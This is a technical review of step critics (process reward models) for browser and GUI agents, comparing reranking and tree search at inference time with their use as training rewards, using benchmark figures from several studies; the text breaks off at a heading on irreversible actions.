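# Step critics for web agents: search at inference time compared with reward in reinforcement learning

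## What a step critic does and the two places it can be used

A web agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks in a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. A step critic, which papers often call a process reward model, is a second model that scores each of the agent's actions, given the task, the page and the history so far. The critic can choose among candidate actions while the agent is running, or it can supply the reward that trains the agent beforehand. Few studies have used one critic for both, and the evidence on which use helps more is limited and mixed, though some researchers expect larger and more reliable gains from choosing actions.

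### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest blue backpack with at least four stars on a shopping site and put it in the cart. At each step the agent receives an observation of the page. This is usually either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's links, buttons and fields with an identifier for each (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025, *WEB-SHEPHERD*). Both leave out the site's database and much else. The agent replies with a single command, such as clicking element 37, typing "backpack" into element 12 or scrolling down. The browser executes it, the page changes, and the cycle repeats.

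The policy is the model that proposes the actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of pages and actions in one attempt. After the attempt, a rule or a judge model can inspect the cart and return one score for the whole trajectory, called the outcome reward.

Suppose the cart ends up holding a blue backpack with 3.8 stars. The agent may have skipped the rating filter at step three, or set it correctly and clicked the neighbouring product at step eight. The outcome reward is zero either way, for the good steps as well as the bad one. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) measured how much information this loses. They built ten websites that log the meaning of every action in the background, and ran agents on 1,800 tasks. Three small agents had similar success rates, between 34% and 37%, but two of them differed in where they failed. UI-TARS reached the right item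 more often than GUI-Owl (49.2% of tasks against 43.3%) but then completed the final action less often (73.9% of those cases against 78.6%).

Success is also a poor label for single steps, because an agent that eventually succeeds may have made useless clicks along the way. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) assembled training data for a critic of phone, web and desktop agents. They judged the final outcome "highly unreliable" as evidence about individual steps, so they created wrong actions instead: repeating a click, not going back after a wrong turn, declaring a task finished too early, and clicking the wrong element.

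### From a checklist to one number

Step critics differ in what they return. The OS-Oracle critic writes a reason and then a yes or no. *WebOperator* (2025), a tree-search system for web agents, scores each candidate action from 0 to 1 before the browser executes anything. Its critic borrows the checklist method of Web-Shepherd, the critic that Kim and colleagues trained.

Web-Shepherd comes in versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Its training data include 9,473 correct actions, taken from human demonstrations of 851 tasks, and 30,960 wrong actions that other models proposed at the same points. The critic first turns the user's instruction into a checklist of subgoals, normally three to five. The subgoals are kept coarse so that agents taking different routes can still earn credit. For example, setting two filters counts as one subgoal. Then, for each proposed action, the critic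 writes a paragraph of feedback and labels every checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No".

The score does not come from the labels themselves. Kim and colleagues take the probability that the model assigns to each label word, count "In Progress" at half weight, and average over the L items of the checklist:

score = (1/L) × sum over items of [P("Yes") + 0.5 × P("In Progress")]

The critic does this for five randomly sampled responses, and the mean of the five is the final score.

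For the backpack task, imagine that the agent has already searched for backpacks and now proposes to click the four-star filter. With illustrative probabilities, one response might give:

| Checklist item | P("Yes") | P("In Progress") | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for backpacks | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Filter for blue and four stars | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Sort by price | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
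| Add the cheapest match to the cart | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The four item scores add up to 1.60, for an average of 0.40. Another candidate, opening the first search result straight away, might get 0.97, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.12, for an average of 0.30, so the filter click scores higher.

The agent's completed search adds the same 0.97 to both candidates' scores. Completed items keep counting, so the score rises through a good attempt however good or bad the latest click was. This does no harm when the critic compares two actions on the same page, but it matters more when comparing scores from different steps, such as step two and step nine, as a training method may have to.

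Kim and colleagues also list the critic's most common mistakes. It gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information one step later. It misread the effect of earlier actions and so favoured repeating them. Some checklists included features the site did not have, such as a filter. If the backpack shop has no rating filter, the second item in the table can never reach a full "Yes", and the critic will keep favouring actions that search for one.

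### Accuracy per step and per trajectory

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test the critic without running an agent. It holds 776 steps from 220 tasks, most of them from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on websites, and 69 from the WebArena test sites. Each step pairs one correct action with four wrong ones. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the critic gives the correct action the highest score, so a random pick would get 20%. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the critic does this at every step.

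The figures below, in percent, are for text input. Except where the table notes otherwise, the critic received a reference checklist.

| Critic | WebArena, step | WebArena, trajectory | Mind2Web cross-domain, step | Mind2Web cross-domain, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 5.8 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.1 | 15.0 | 40.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 15.0 | 51.3 | 11.6 |
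| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.7 | 5.0 | 40.3 | 5.8 |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 85.5 | 60.0 | 79.1 | 47.1 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 95.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 61.2 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B, its own checklist | 94.2 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 43.8 |

The paper's headline comparison is 85.0% for Web-Shepherd against 5.0% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini did so badly partly because it had no checklist; with one, it scored 15.0%. The WebArena part of the benchmark also appears to have only twenty tasks, since every trajectory accuracy reported for it is a multiple of five, so 85% would mean seventeen tasks. GPT-4o-mini and models of the Qwen2.5-VL family supplied wrong actions for both Web-Shepherd's training data and the benchmark, so the critic may have learned what those models' mistakes look like and could do worse on another policy's mistakes. These points can't explain the whole gap over the prompted models, but they are reasons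 to discount its size.

Per-step accuracy is higher than whole-task accuracy mostly because errors compound over steps. If a critic ranks the right action first with probability p at each step, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps of a task right with probability pⁿ. The WebArena tasks in the benchmark average about 3.45 steps, so a per-step accuracy of 0.957 gives 0.957^3.45 ≈ 0.86, close to the reported 85%.

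Real attempts run longer, with agents averaging between 14 and 35 interface steps per task in the tests by Chung and colleagues. At 95.7% accuracy per step, the chance of a run with no errors is 64% over ten steps and 42% over twenty. At 90% accuracy the chances are 35% and 12%, and at 80% they are 11% and about 1%. Even a critic that is right 99% of the time makes at least one error in 18% of twenty-step tasks.

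Requiring every step to be correct is stricter than requiring the agent to finish the task, though, because agents can press "back" and many pages offer more than one good action. But WebRewardBench is easier than live use in one respect, because it always includes a correct action among the five, while a live policy may propose none.

Prompted models look more competitive in other tests. On 738 proposed actions that human experts labelled right or wrong, Wu and colleagues measured 68.0% accuracy for their trained critic, 68.2% for GPT-5, 67.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these results is impressive, since guessing would get about half right. On the web portion alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the trained critic, 66.2% to 62.2%.

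For desktop agents, *CUARewardBench* (2025) defines the critic's job as predicting whether a finished trajectory succeeded and whether each step was correct. On this benchmark, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.7% step accuracy for a prompted GPT-5 and 81.3% for its own method, which runs a general model through several rounds of scoring.

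*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the hardest of these tests. It had people label 5,634 steps taken by computer-use agents, and it chose trajectories whose outcomes were hard to judge from the screenshots. Only about 500 of the steps were errors. The system with the best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms caught 43% of them, and about half of the steps it flagged were fine. Picking the best of five actions when four are known to be wrong is evidently easier than spotting an occasional bad step in a long, mostly competent attempt.

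### Two uses for one score

Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models for language models, sorts the uses of a reward by whether the model's weights change. For a step critic the division looks like this:

| | Choosing actions while the agent works | Reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the score | Decides which action the browser executes | Changes the policy's weights |
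| When the critic runs | At the steps of every live task | During training; it can be absent afterwards |
| What the critic can take as input | The page and history up to now | The finished trajectory, later pages included |
| Main cost | Extra candidates and critic calls on every task | Many practice attempts and the training itself |

The simplest way to choose actions is reranking, also called best-of-N, in which the policy proposes N candidate actions at a step and the browser executes the one the critic scores highest. Tree search explores several branches and uses the critic to decide which one to extend and when to go back. A critic that scores only whole attempts fits badly here, because the agent has to choose an action before executing it. In mathematics a model can write eight solutions and keep the best, but, as Kim and colleagues point out, an agent that makes eight attempts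 at booking a flight may have bought eight tickets.

In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts tasks, each attempt earns a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions behind high scores more probable. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how far any one update can move the policy. It normally also trains a second network to predict the score, and the policy learns from the difference between the predicted and actual scores. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) doesn't use a second network. Instead, the policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If the only score is an outcome reward, standard GRPO reinforces or discourages every action in an attempt equally, including useless clicks. Step scores offer a way to distinguish useful actions from useless ones, and there are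 several formulas for including them in training.

The critic's mistakes also last longer when its scores are used for training. Reranking leaves the policy unchanged, so switching off the critic removes its effect, whereas a policy trained on the critic's scores keeps whatever it learned from them, including the mistakes.

Not every critic can be used in both places. Web-Shepherd and OS-Oracle judge an action before it happens. Shang and colleagues' method uses later actions and screenshots to decide whether an earlier click was useful, and Wan and colleagues classify steps from a timeline of the whole attempt. That later information is available in training but not to an agent about to click, which is one reason few studies compare the two uses directly. Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd only at inference time, where the 8B version raised a GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate from 23.64%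 to 34.55%. They left reinforcement learning to future work because of the computation it requires.

The question is what the same critic adds in each place and how reliable the gain is. The gain has to be measured by true success, meaning whether the agent did the task according to a check that the critic does not control. Three test environments supply most of those checks.

- WebArena-lite has 165 browser tasks on self-hosted sites: a shop, a content management system, a Reddit-style forum, GitLab and a map. It is a subset of the 812-task WebArena with corrected checking code.
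- AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in phone apps, with rules that decide success.
- OSWorld sets open-ended tasks on a real desktop, and scripts inspect the final state. Chrome is one of its applications, so a slice of it is browser work. Training studies tend to use only part of it: Shang and colleagues took Chrome and two LibreOffice programs, and Wan and colleagues took three domains with 12 to 24 training and test tasks in each.

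Rule-based checks make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues compared their verdicts with a model judge's on about 1,000 computer-use attempts and found 71 disagreements. In a blind review of those cases, people agreed with the judge more often than with the rule.

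## Reranking candidate actions before one is executed

With reranking, the agent goes through four operations at every step:

1. Sample N candidate actions from the policy, given the task, the page and the history.
2. Merge duplicates, so that the critic scores each distinct action once.
3. Score each distinct candidate.
4. Execute the candidate with the highest score, and start again on the page that results.

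With reranking, the agent executes only the highest-ranked candidate on the website. Reranking doesn't include backtracking, so after a bad click the agent continues from the resulting page unless the policy proposes pressing "back".

### Sampling, merging and scoring

A language model's temperature sets how random its output is. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most probable next word, which produces the greedy action, the one the agent would take without a critic. Getting different candidates requires a higher temperature or a different prompt. Kim and colleagues draw 20 responses from the policy at temperature 1.0 and keep the five most frequent actions. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the greedy action and adds eight samples at temperature 1.0. *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) prompts the policy for three actions at once.

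Merging duplicate proposals is easy when the agent names its target by an identifier, because two clicks on element 37 are the same string. An agent that reads screenshots gives coordinates instead, and two clicks on one button rarely hit the same pixel. Fan and colleagues divide the image into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and merge actions of the same type if their points share a cell and any typed text or scroll direction matches. This reduces their nine proposals to 4.7 distinct candidates on average. Rules like this cannot merge typing into a search box with clicking the box before typing, although both are the same plan.

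A critic's accuracy depends on how its score is computed. Kim and colleagues tried several ways of computing a score from the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd. Using only the labels from a single response, the critic ranked the right action first on 67.4% of the benchmark's steps. Using the probabilities of the label words raised that to 79.2%, and averaging those probabilities over five responses raised it to 86.1%. Labels alone produce ties because a checklist of four items with three possible labels has only nine possible averages. Fan and colleagues also got many ties when they asked Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, to rate each candidate from 0 to 100. Of 107,767 candidates, 56% got exactly 95, and 82% got 85, 90, 95 or 100. In a tie, Kim and colleagues' agent executes the action that the policy sampled more often, while Fan and colleagues' agent executes the earlier candidate in a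 list that starts with the greedy one.

Reranking requires proposing and scoring several actions at every step. The scoring can be cheap. Kim and colleagues put the cost of scoring 1,000 instances at $4.67 for the smaller Web-Shepherd and $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini. Fan and colleagues paid $0.83 to score the candidates of 1,000 steps with their critic and $34.93 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sampling the additional actions from the policy adds to these costs.

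### The ceiling set by the policy's samples

A reranker can only pick an action that the policy proposed. If none of the candidates is correct, even a perfect critic fails, so the step success rate cannot exceed the share of steps with at least one correct candidate.

Fan and colleagues measured this limit on 6,418 recorded steps from 1,013 tasks in Multimodal-Mind2Web, which adds screenshots to the Mind2Web demonstrations. They counted an action as correct if it targeted the same element as the human's action and performed the same operation with the same value. Their main policies were GUI-R1-3B and GUI-R1-7B, which were trained with reinforcement learning to operate graphical interfaces, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the general model GUI-R1-3B was built from.

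| Policy | Greedy action right | Right action among the nine | Bel's choice right | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 38.0% | 63.2% | 50.8% | 51% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 47.8% | 68.1% | 53.5% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.3% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 70% |

A critic could therefore correct many of the policy's errors. On about a quarter of steps, GUI-R1-3B's greedy action was wrong but one of its other samples was right. On more than a third of steps, none of its nine proposals was right. If the policy had the same 38% chance of being right on every try at every step, nine tries would include a right action almost 99% of the time. The actual figure is 63% because the errors cluster on steps where the policy is wrong however many times it is sampled. This clustering also explains why drawing more samples eventually stops helping. On the paper's six other sets of recorded steps,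 Bel's gain for GUI-R1-3B grew with each doubling of the samples up to eight and stayed level at sixteen.

The measured ceiling is somewhat too low. Mind2Web records one human's action per step, so a different but workable click counts as wrong. In 363 of the steps, the page view had no valid target or the screenshot was missing, so no policy could have succeeded.

Biré and colleagues studied the same limit in one live task, searching Google Flights for return flights from Chicago to London. Their agent consistently failed with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy, while an agent built on GPT-4.1 consistently succeeded. They used GPT-4.1's successful run as the standard and checked whether the smaller model had proposed the right action at each step. The right action was missing from its proposals in 50.3% of steps, the largest category, and they concluded that the proposals were the main bottleneck.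 This is only one task, but the conclusion agrees with the Mind2Web figures.

One way to get past the limits of the initial candidates is to have the policy use the critic's feedback to write a new one. On WebArena-lite, Kim and colleagues gave the policy Web-Shepherd's written feedback whenever an action scored lower than the previous step's action. They let the policy revise the action up to twice, then executed the best-scoring version. This raised the number of tasks a GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 39 to 46 of 165. Plain reranking with the same critic reached 57, so in this test choosing among several independent proposals worked better than revising one.

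### Live results in a browser

The counts below are Kim and colleagues' success rates on WebArena-lite, converted to tasks completed out of 165. Each agent chose among five candidate actions per step.

| Policy | Critic | Success rate | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 23.64% | 39 | |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% | 26 | −13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 24.24% | 40 | +1 |
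| GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.12% | 53 | +14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.55% | 57 | +18 |
| GPT-4o | none | 31.52% | 52 | |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 26.67% | 44 | −8 |
| GPT-4o | Web-Shepherd 3B | 36.97% | 61 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | Web-Shepherd 8B | 39.39% | 65 | +13 |

Kim and colleagues give no error bars, but rough ones can be calculated. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n], which is about five points with 165 tasks. The 95% interval for the GPT-4o-mini agent's gain of 10.9 points therefore runs from about 1 to 21 points. For the GPT-4o agent, the interval is about −2 to 18 for the gain of 7.9 points and about −15 to 5 for the loss of 4.8 points with GPT-4o-mini as the critic, so neither result is clearly different from zero by itself. The difference between the two critics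 is clearer. With GPT-4o as the policy, the agent solved 21 more tasks when Web-Shepherd 8B chose the actions instead of GPT-4o-mini, a difference of 12.7 points with an interval from about 3 to 23.

This calculation treats the runs as independent, although every agent attempted the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison would probably give narrower intervals. Still, the main evidence that Web-Shepherd helps at all is that both sizes of the critic helped both policies.

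The gain was uneven across sites. Web-Shepherd 8B helped the GPT-4o-mini agent complete 18 more tasks, including eight on the content management system and five on the map. With GPT-4o as the policy, the agent completed fewer tasks on GitLab (15 of 32, down from 18) but more on every other site.

Biré and colleagues tested on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real public websites. Because those sites change, they used 590 tasks that other developers had updated. Unlike Web-Shepherd, their critic learns only from recorded attempts and whether each one succeeded, without labels for single steps.

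The critic is a Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Since the only reward is a 1 for completing the task, Q works out to something like a discounted chance of success. To learn it offline, from recordings alone, Biré and colleagues use implicit Q-learning. This method fits a second function, V(s), the value of being in state s, by minimising

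|τ − 1[u < 0]| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

With τ = 0.8, the loss weights underestimates of V four times as heavily as overestimates, so V settles near the value of the better actions recorded for that state. Training then fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which passes credit for a final success back to earlier steps. A useless click in a successful attempt tends to lose credit, because the same situation also occurs in attempts that did better or finished sooner. The method also never uses the value of an untried action, for which a learned function is least reliable.

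Only a light network is trained, on top of a frozen vision-language model that turns the state, the action and the task into vectors. Collecting the training data takes more work, with 9,060 recorded attempts for the GPT-4.1 policy, 15,112 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 17,250 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Biré and colleagues gathered these attempts in rounds, and the partly trained critic chose actions in the later rounds. Each critic therefore learned from the mistakes of the policy whose actions it would later rerank, which avoids the mismatch that may arise when a critic is trained on other models' mistakes.

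| Policy | Asked for one action | Random pick of three | Best-of-Q's pick of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |

Each figure is an average over three runs, with a reported error of about ±1 point. Better policies gain fewer points, but they also have fewer failures left to fix. Best-of-Q removed 28% of the 7B model's failures, 24% of the 72B model's and 36% of GPT-4.1's. Web-Shepherd 8B, tested on a different benchmark and trained on far less data, removed 14% of the GPT-4o-mini agent's failures and 12% of GPT-4o's.

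For the two stronger policies, choosing at random among three proposed actions lowered performance by over ten points, so the additional proposals were mostly worse than what the model would have done if asked for one action. For the 7B model, a random choice made almost no difference, which suggests that its preferred action was hardly better than its alternatives. The critic has to make up the loss from the weaker proposals before it can improve on the plain agent. With GPT-4.1, it scored 16.7 points above random choice and 6.4 points above the plain agent.

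### Bel: drawing the action and keeping the first choice

Bel trains neither the policy nor the critic. Its critic is Jev, a commercial model that reads images and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. The method's main idea is to mark each candidate click on the screenshot given to the critic. A click written as text is a pair of coordinates, which makes it hard to tell whether it would land on "Add to cart" or on the button beside it. Fan and colleagues give each candidate its own copy of the screenshot and draw a translucent red circle where the click would land. Actions without a position, such as scrolling, go to the critic as text with the unmarked screenshot.

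With GUI-R1-3B as the policy, a critic that read the action only as text gave a small part of the gain. Adding the screenshot but leaving the click as coordinates gave more, and only marking the click on the screenshot gave the full gain. The style of the mark hardly mattered. Circles half or twice the original size, an outline without fill and a green circle all kept gains between 4.4 and 4.9 points.

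Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. Each call asks six questions, and the score is the probability of the answer "correct" to the question of whether the agent's decision is correct or incorrect, where "correct" also means that the agent should execute it. On one benchmark of single steps, this answer was right 73.5% of the time. The answer to a near-synonym in the same call, "Is this decision correct?", was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a rule that looked only at the type of action. Fan and colleagues used a separate development set of phone tasks to choose which answer would supply the score.

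The critic does not simply get its way. Let p₀ be its score for the greedy action and p* the highest score among the candidates. The agent executes the top-scoring candidate only if

p₀ < τ and p* − p₀ ≥ m

and otherwise keeps the greedy action. The threshold τ protects a greedy action that already scores well, and the margin m protects it against narrow defeats. With τ = 0.8 and m = 0.2, a greedy action that scores 0.85 survives a rival at 0.99, and one that scores 0.55 survives a rival at 0.70 but loses to one at 0.80.

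Fan and colleagues chose τ and m for each policy on the development set. For both GUI-R1 models the best margin was zero, so the rule kept the greedy action if it scored at least 0.8 (0.6 for the 7B model) and otherwise took the highest-scoring candidate. The gain depended mainly on τ and hardly on m. All 45 combinations they tried beat the greedy action for each of the three policies in the table above. Choosing the pair from 100 development tasks instead of all 1,016 lowered the result by less than half a point, so the method needs some labelled steps, but not many.

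#### Recorded steps

On the web steps of Multimodal-Mind2Web, Bel had the highest step success of every selector. All the selectors chose from the same candidates.

| Selector | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy action) | 38.0% | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.5% | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| GUI-Critic-R1, a trained critic | 39.3% | 48.5% | 26.6% |
| ICM-r2, a trained critic | 45.3% | 50.3% | 30.8% |
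| GUI-Actor's verifier, trained on clicks | 35.9% | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 46.0% | 49.5% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, prompted | 41.1% | 49.3% | 23.6% |
| Bel | 50.8% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

The trained critics in this comparison are used outside the setting they were trained for. ICM-r2, from the GAIA project, learned from phone actions in two datasets, one of which is also in GUI-Critic-R1's training data. ICM-r2 was still Bel's closest rival for two of the three policies. Fan and colleagues did not include Web-Shepherd, which learned from web pages, so the table gives little evidence of how Bel compares with a critic trained for the web.

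The evaluation also used six sets of recorded steps from phone, web and desktop screens. Bel raised average step success across the six by 4.7 points for GUI-R1-3B (from 60.7% to 65.4%), by 2.8 for GUI-R1-7B and by 12.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The criterion is looser on these sets, because a click counts as right if it lands within 14% of the screen from the recorded point. With the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B as the policy, the average gain was 5.2 points, but the gains were smaller on the two web sets (1.4 and 5.0 points) than on two of the phone sets (9.9 and 9.8).

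Gains per step produce small gains per task when every step has to be right. On the phone development set of 1,393 tasks, the share in which GUI-R1-3B got every step right rose from 8.6% (about 120 tasks) to 11.2% (156 tasks).

#### Live tasks

Fan and colleagues also ran Bel live, with each task's own test deciding success. They used AndroidWorld and an Android version of MiniWoB++, a collection of small interface tasks such as ticking the right boxes and pressing Submit. Both ran in phone emulators, so Bel has no live result on ordinary websites. The policies were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and Bel kept the thresholds chosen for GUI-R1-3B. Task success rose significantly in all four combinations. These are the 95% intervals for Bel's lead over majority voting, in points:

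| Policy | AndroidWorld | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6 to 13.5 | 5.4 to 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.9 to 11.5 | 0.7 to 10.1 |

Fan and colleagues added the third of their three runs per task after analysing the first two, which makes the intervals slightly less trustworthy than they look. Bel was ahead of the prompted Qwen3-VL-8B judge, which saw the same marks and used the same type of override rule, in all four settings, but only one lead, of 6.5 points, was significant. Much of what Bel adds in live use may therefore come from the marks and the override rule, which any critic that reads images could use.

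### How much of the gain needs a critic

Majority voting uses the same samples but no critic, and the agent executes the action that the policy proposed most often. Any gain from voting comes from sampling the policy several times, so a critic should be credited only with the improvement it adds beyond that.

Voting recovered little of Bel's gain for the three small policies. On the web steps, it recovered 35% for each of the GUI-R1 models and 8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On the other six sets, it recovered between 4% and 17%. Voting cannot select a correct action that few of the samples propose, so choosing that action requires a method that looks at the page.

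With Qwen3-VL-235B as the policy, the result was very different. On the web steps, the greedy action was right 56.9% of the time, majority voting 60.2% and Bel 60.9%, so voting achieved about four fifths of Bel's gain. A variant of voting that lets nearby clicks support one another reached 60.7%. Over the other six sets, this variant reached 72.7% and Bel 73.0%, compared with the greedy action's 67.8%. The critic cost money and had to evaluate every candidate, and it was a few tenths of a point more accurate than counting votes.

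This is likely because a strong policy's mistakes at a given step are more often slips, which differ from sample to sample, while a weak policy makes the same mistake every time. One large model is not enough to establish this, and the test used recorded steps, not live tasks. Still, the result means we can't assume that findings from small policies carry over to the large models people would deploy.

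Fan and colleagues also tested CATTS, a method that votes by default and calls the policy again to judge its own candidates only when the vote is close. On the web steps, it did about as well as voting alone, scoring 42.3%, 48.4% and 21.1% with the three small policies.

The live browser studies don't show whether a critic chooses better actions than a simple vote among samples. Kim and colleagues compare reranking with an agent that proposes one action, but have no arm that executes the most frequent of the 20 samples. Because only the five most frequent candidates reach the critic, some of the rise from 39 to 57 completed tasks could come from sampling 20 times. Sampling probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because the agent completed only 40 tasks when GPT-4o-mini was the critic and the candidates were produced in the same way. But GPT-4o-mini may have rejected good actions that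 a vote would have chosen, and only an arm that uses a vote could settle this. Biré and colleagues ask for a list of three actions, so there are no votes to count, and their baseline of picking an action at random is much weaker than a vote.

### When reranking hurts

A critic changes step success by the share of steps where it replaces a wrong greedy action with a right one, minus the share where it replaces a right greedy action with a wrong one. A better policy chooses the wrong action less often, so the critic has fewer chances to help and more chances to do harm.

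The same critic can help a weak policy and harm a stronger one. Suppose a critic fixes 60% of the steps where the policy's first choice is wrong but another candidate is right, and spoils 10% of the steps where the first choice is already right. If the policy is right on 40% of steps and has a right alternative on another 25%, the critic gains 15 percentage points and loses 4, for a net gain of 11. If the policy is right on 80% of steps and has a right alternative on another 10%, the critic gains 6 points and loses 8, for a net loss of 2.

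The measured cases fit this pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as critic, the GPT-4o-mini agent's result barely changed (39 tasks to 40), and the GPT-4o agent completed eight fewer tasks, though that drop is within sampling error. GUI-Actor's verifier checks only whether a click lands in the intended place and gives every action without a click a score of zero. On the web steps, it raised the weakest policy's score from 19.3% to 26.6% and lowered the scores of both GUI-R1 models by more than two points.

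What makes a critic weak can be as simple as its instructions or its training data. Without a checklist, the GPT-4o-mini critic took the GPT-4o-mini agent from 39 tasks down to 26. Kim and colleagues also trained a version of Web-Shepherd on one wrong action for every right one instead of four. The agent then completed 41 tasks instead of 53, barely more than with no critic. (The paper labels this comparison as the 8B model, but the 53 matches its results for the 3B model.)

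Even a good critic often picks a wrong action when the candidates include both right and wrong ones. On recorded steps of this kind, the critic behind Bel gave its top score to a right action 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the policy. The prompted Qwen3-VL-8B judge did so 62% to 71% of the time, and GUI-Critic-R1 49% to 59%. An agent that always followed such a critic would discard many correct actions, so the override rule keeps the greedy action when it already scores well. On the recorded steps, this rule did at least as well as always taking the top-scored action and changed far fewer steps.

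Identical or similar candidates cause a less obvious problem. In the live AndroidWorld runs, Qwen3-VL-8B produced more than one distinct action on only half of its steps, so there was often nothing to rerank. In 154 of the 248 cases where the model decided to end the task, all its samples agreed, so the critic did not score the decision even when it was premature. Other candidates look alike but do different things, such as clicks on two neighbouring backpacks. The difference between their scores may be smaller than the critic's noise. When Fan and colleagues scored 10,319 candidates twice, the two scores differed by 0.04 on average. With a margin of zero, a lead that small is enough to replace the greedy action.

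Wrongly overriding a decision to stop can undo finished work. In Bel's four live settings, when the policy wanted to end the task and at least one sample disagreed, the critic overruled the ending 76% to 92% of the time, while majority voting did so at most a quarter of the time. Many of the endings the critic overruled were presumably premature, since overall success went up and premature stops were the most common mistake that Bel repaired on one of the recorded phone sets. Fan and colleagues do not report how many of the overruled endings were correct. An agent that keeps tapping after it has finished may lose a point on a phone benchmark, but on a shopping site it may change an order it has already placed.

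## Tree search guided by a critic

Unlike reranking, tree search lets the agent go back after a bad click. After the agent executes an action, the critic scores the resulting page and adds it to a queue of pages the agent could continue from. The agent always continues from the highest-scoring page in the queue, which may be one it left several clicks ago.

In reranking, the critic judges a click from the current page, so it has to predict what the click will do. In the first tree searches for the web, the critic judged the page that the click had produced. That is easier, but the agent has to click first, and some clicks on a website can't be undone.

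### Best-first search

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, gave web agents a best-first search, which later systems extended. It starts from the agent's current page and repeats these operations:

1. Take the page with the highest score from the queue.
2. Have the critic score this page from 0 to 1, given the task and the screenshots of all pages on the way to it.
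3. If the score is the highest so far, record the page as the best one found.
4. If the score reaches a set threshold, or the critic has scored c pages, stop and return to the best page found.
5. Otherwise, unless the page is already d steps deep, sample actions from the policy, keep the b most frequent and add the pages they lead to to the queue.

Koh and colleagues set the branching factor b and depth d to 5 and the search budget c to 20. They sampled 20 actions from the policy and kept the five most frequent. Their critic is a general multimodal model with a prompt, and its score is an average over several chains of reasoning. *ExACT* (2024), another tree-search method, uses a critic of this kind and a second one in which several model instances debate how promising a page is.

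A new page enters the queue with the score of the page it came from and gets its own score only when the agent takes it out of the queue. The five pages that follow from one page therefore start with equal scores, and the critic can't rank them until the agent visits them. Scoring each page immediately would have made the agent go back and forth between pages more often.

In the backpack task, with two actions per page and invented scores, the critic gives the shop's front page 0.2. The policy proposes searching for "blue backpack" and opening the "Bags" category, and both resulting pages enter the queue at 0.2. The agent visits the search results first, and the critic scores them 0.5. The policy then proposes setting the four-star filter and opening the first product, and these two pages enter the queue at 0.5. The filtered list is empty and scores 0.1. The queue now holds the product page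 at 0.5, the "Bags" category at 0.2 and the pages that follow from the empty list at 0.1, so the agent goes to the product page, whereas a reranking agent would still be on the empty list.

Search raised the success rates of both policies that Koh and colleagues tested on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 browser tasks that require looking at images. GPT-4o rose from 18.9% to 26.4%, and the open model Llama-3-70B from 7.6% to 16.7%. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, GPT-4o with search reached 19.2%, a relative gain of 28%, which implies about 15% without search. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's gain is about 4 to 11 points on VisualWebArena and about 0.5 to 8 points on WebArena. The agents with search could take at most five actions per task, but on VisualWebArena GPT-4o with search also beat a GPT-4o agent without search that could take thirty actions and completed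 19.8% of the tasks. People did far better than all of these agents, completing 89% of the VisualWebArena tasks and 78% of the WebArena tasks.

### Actions that the agent cannot undo

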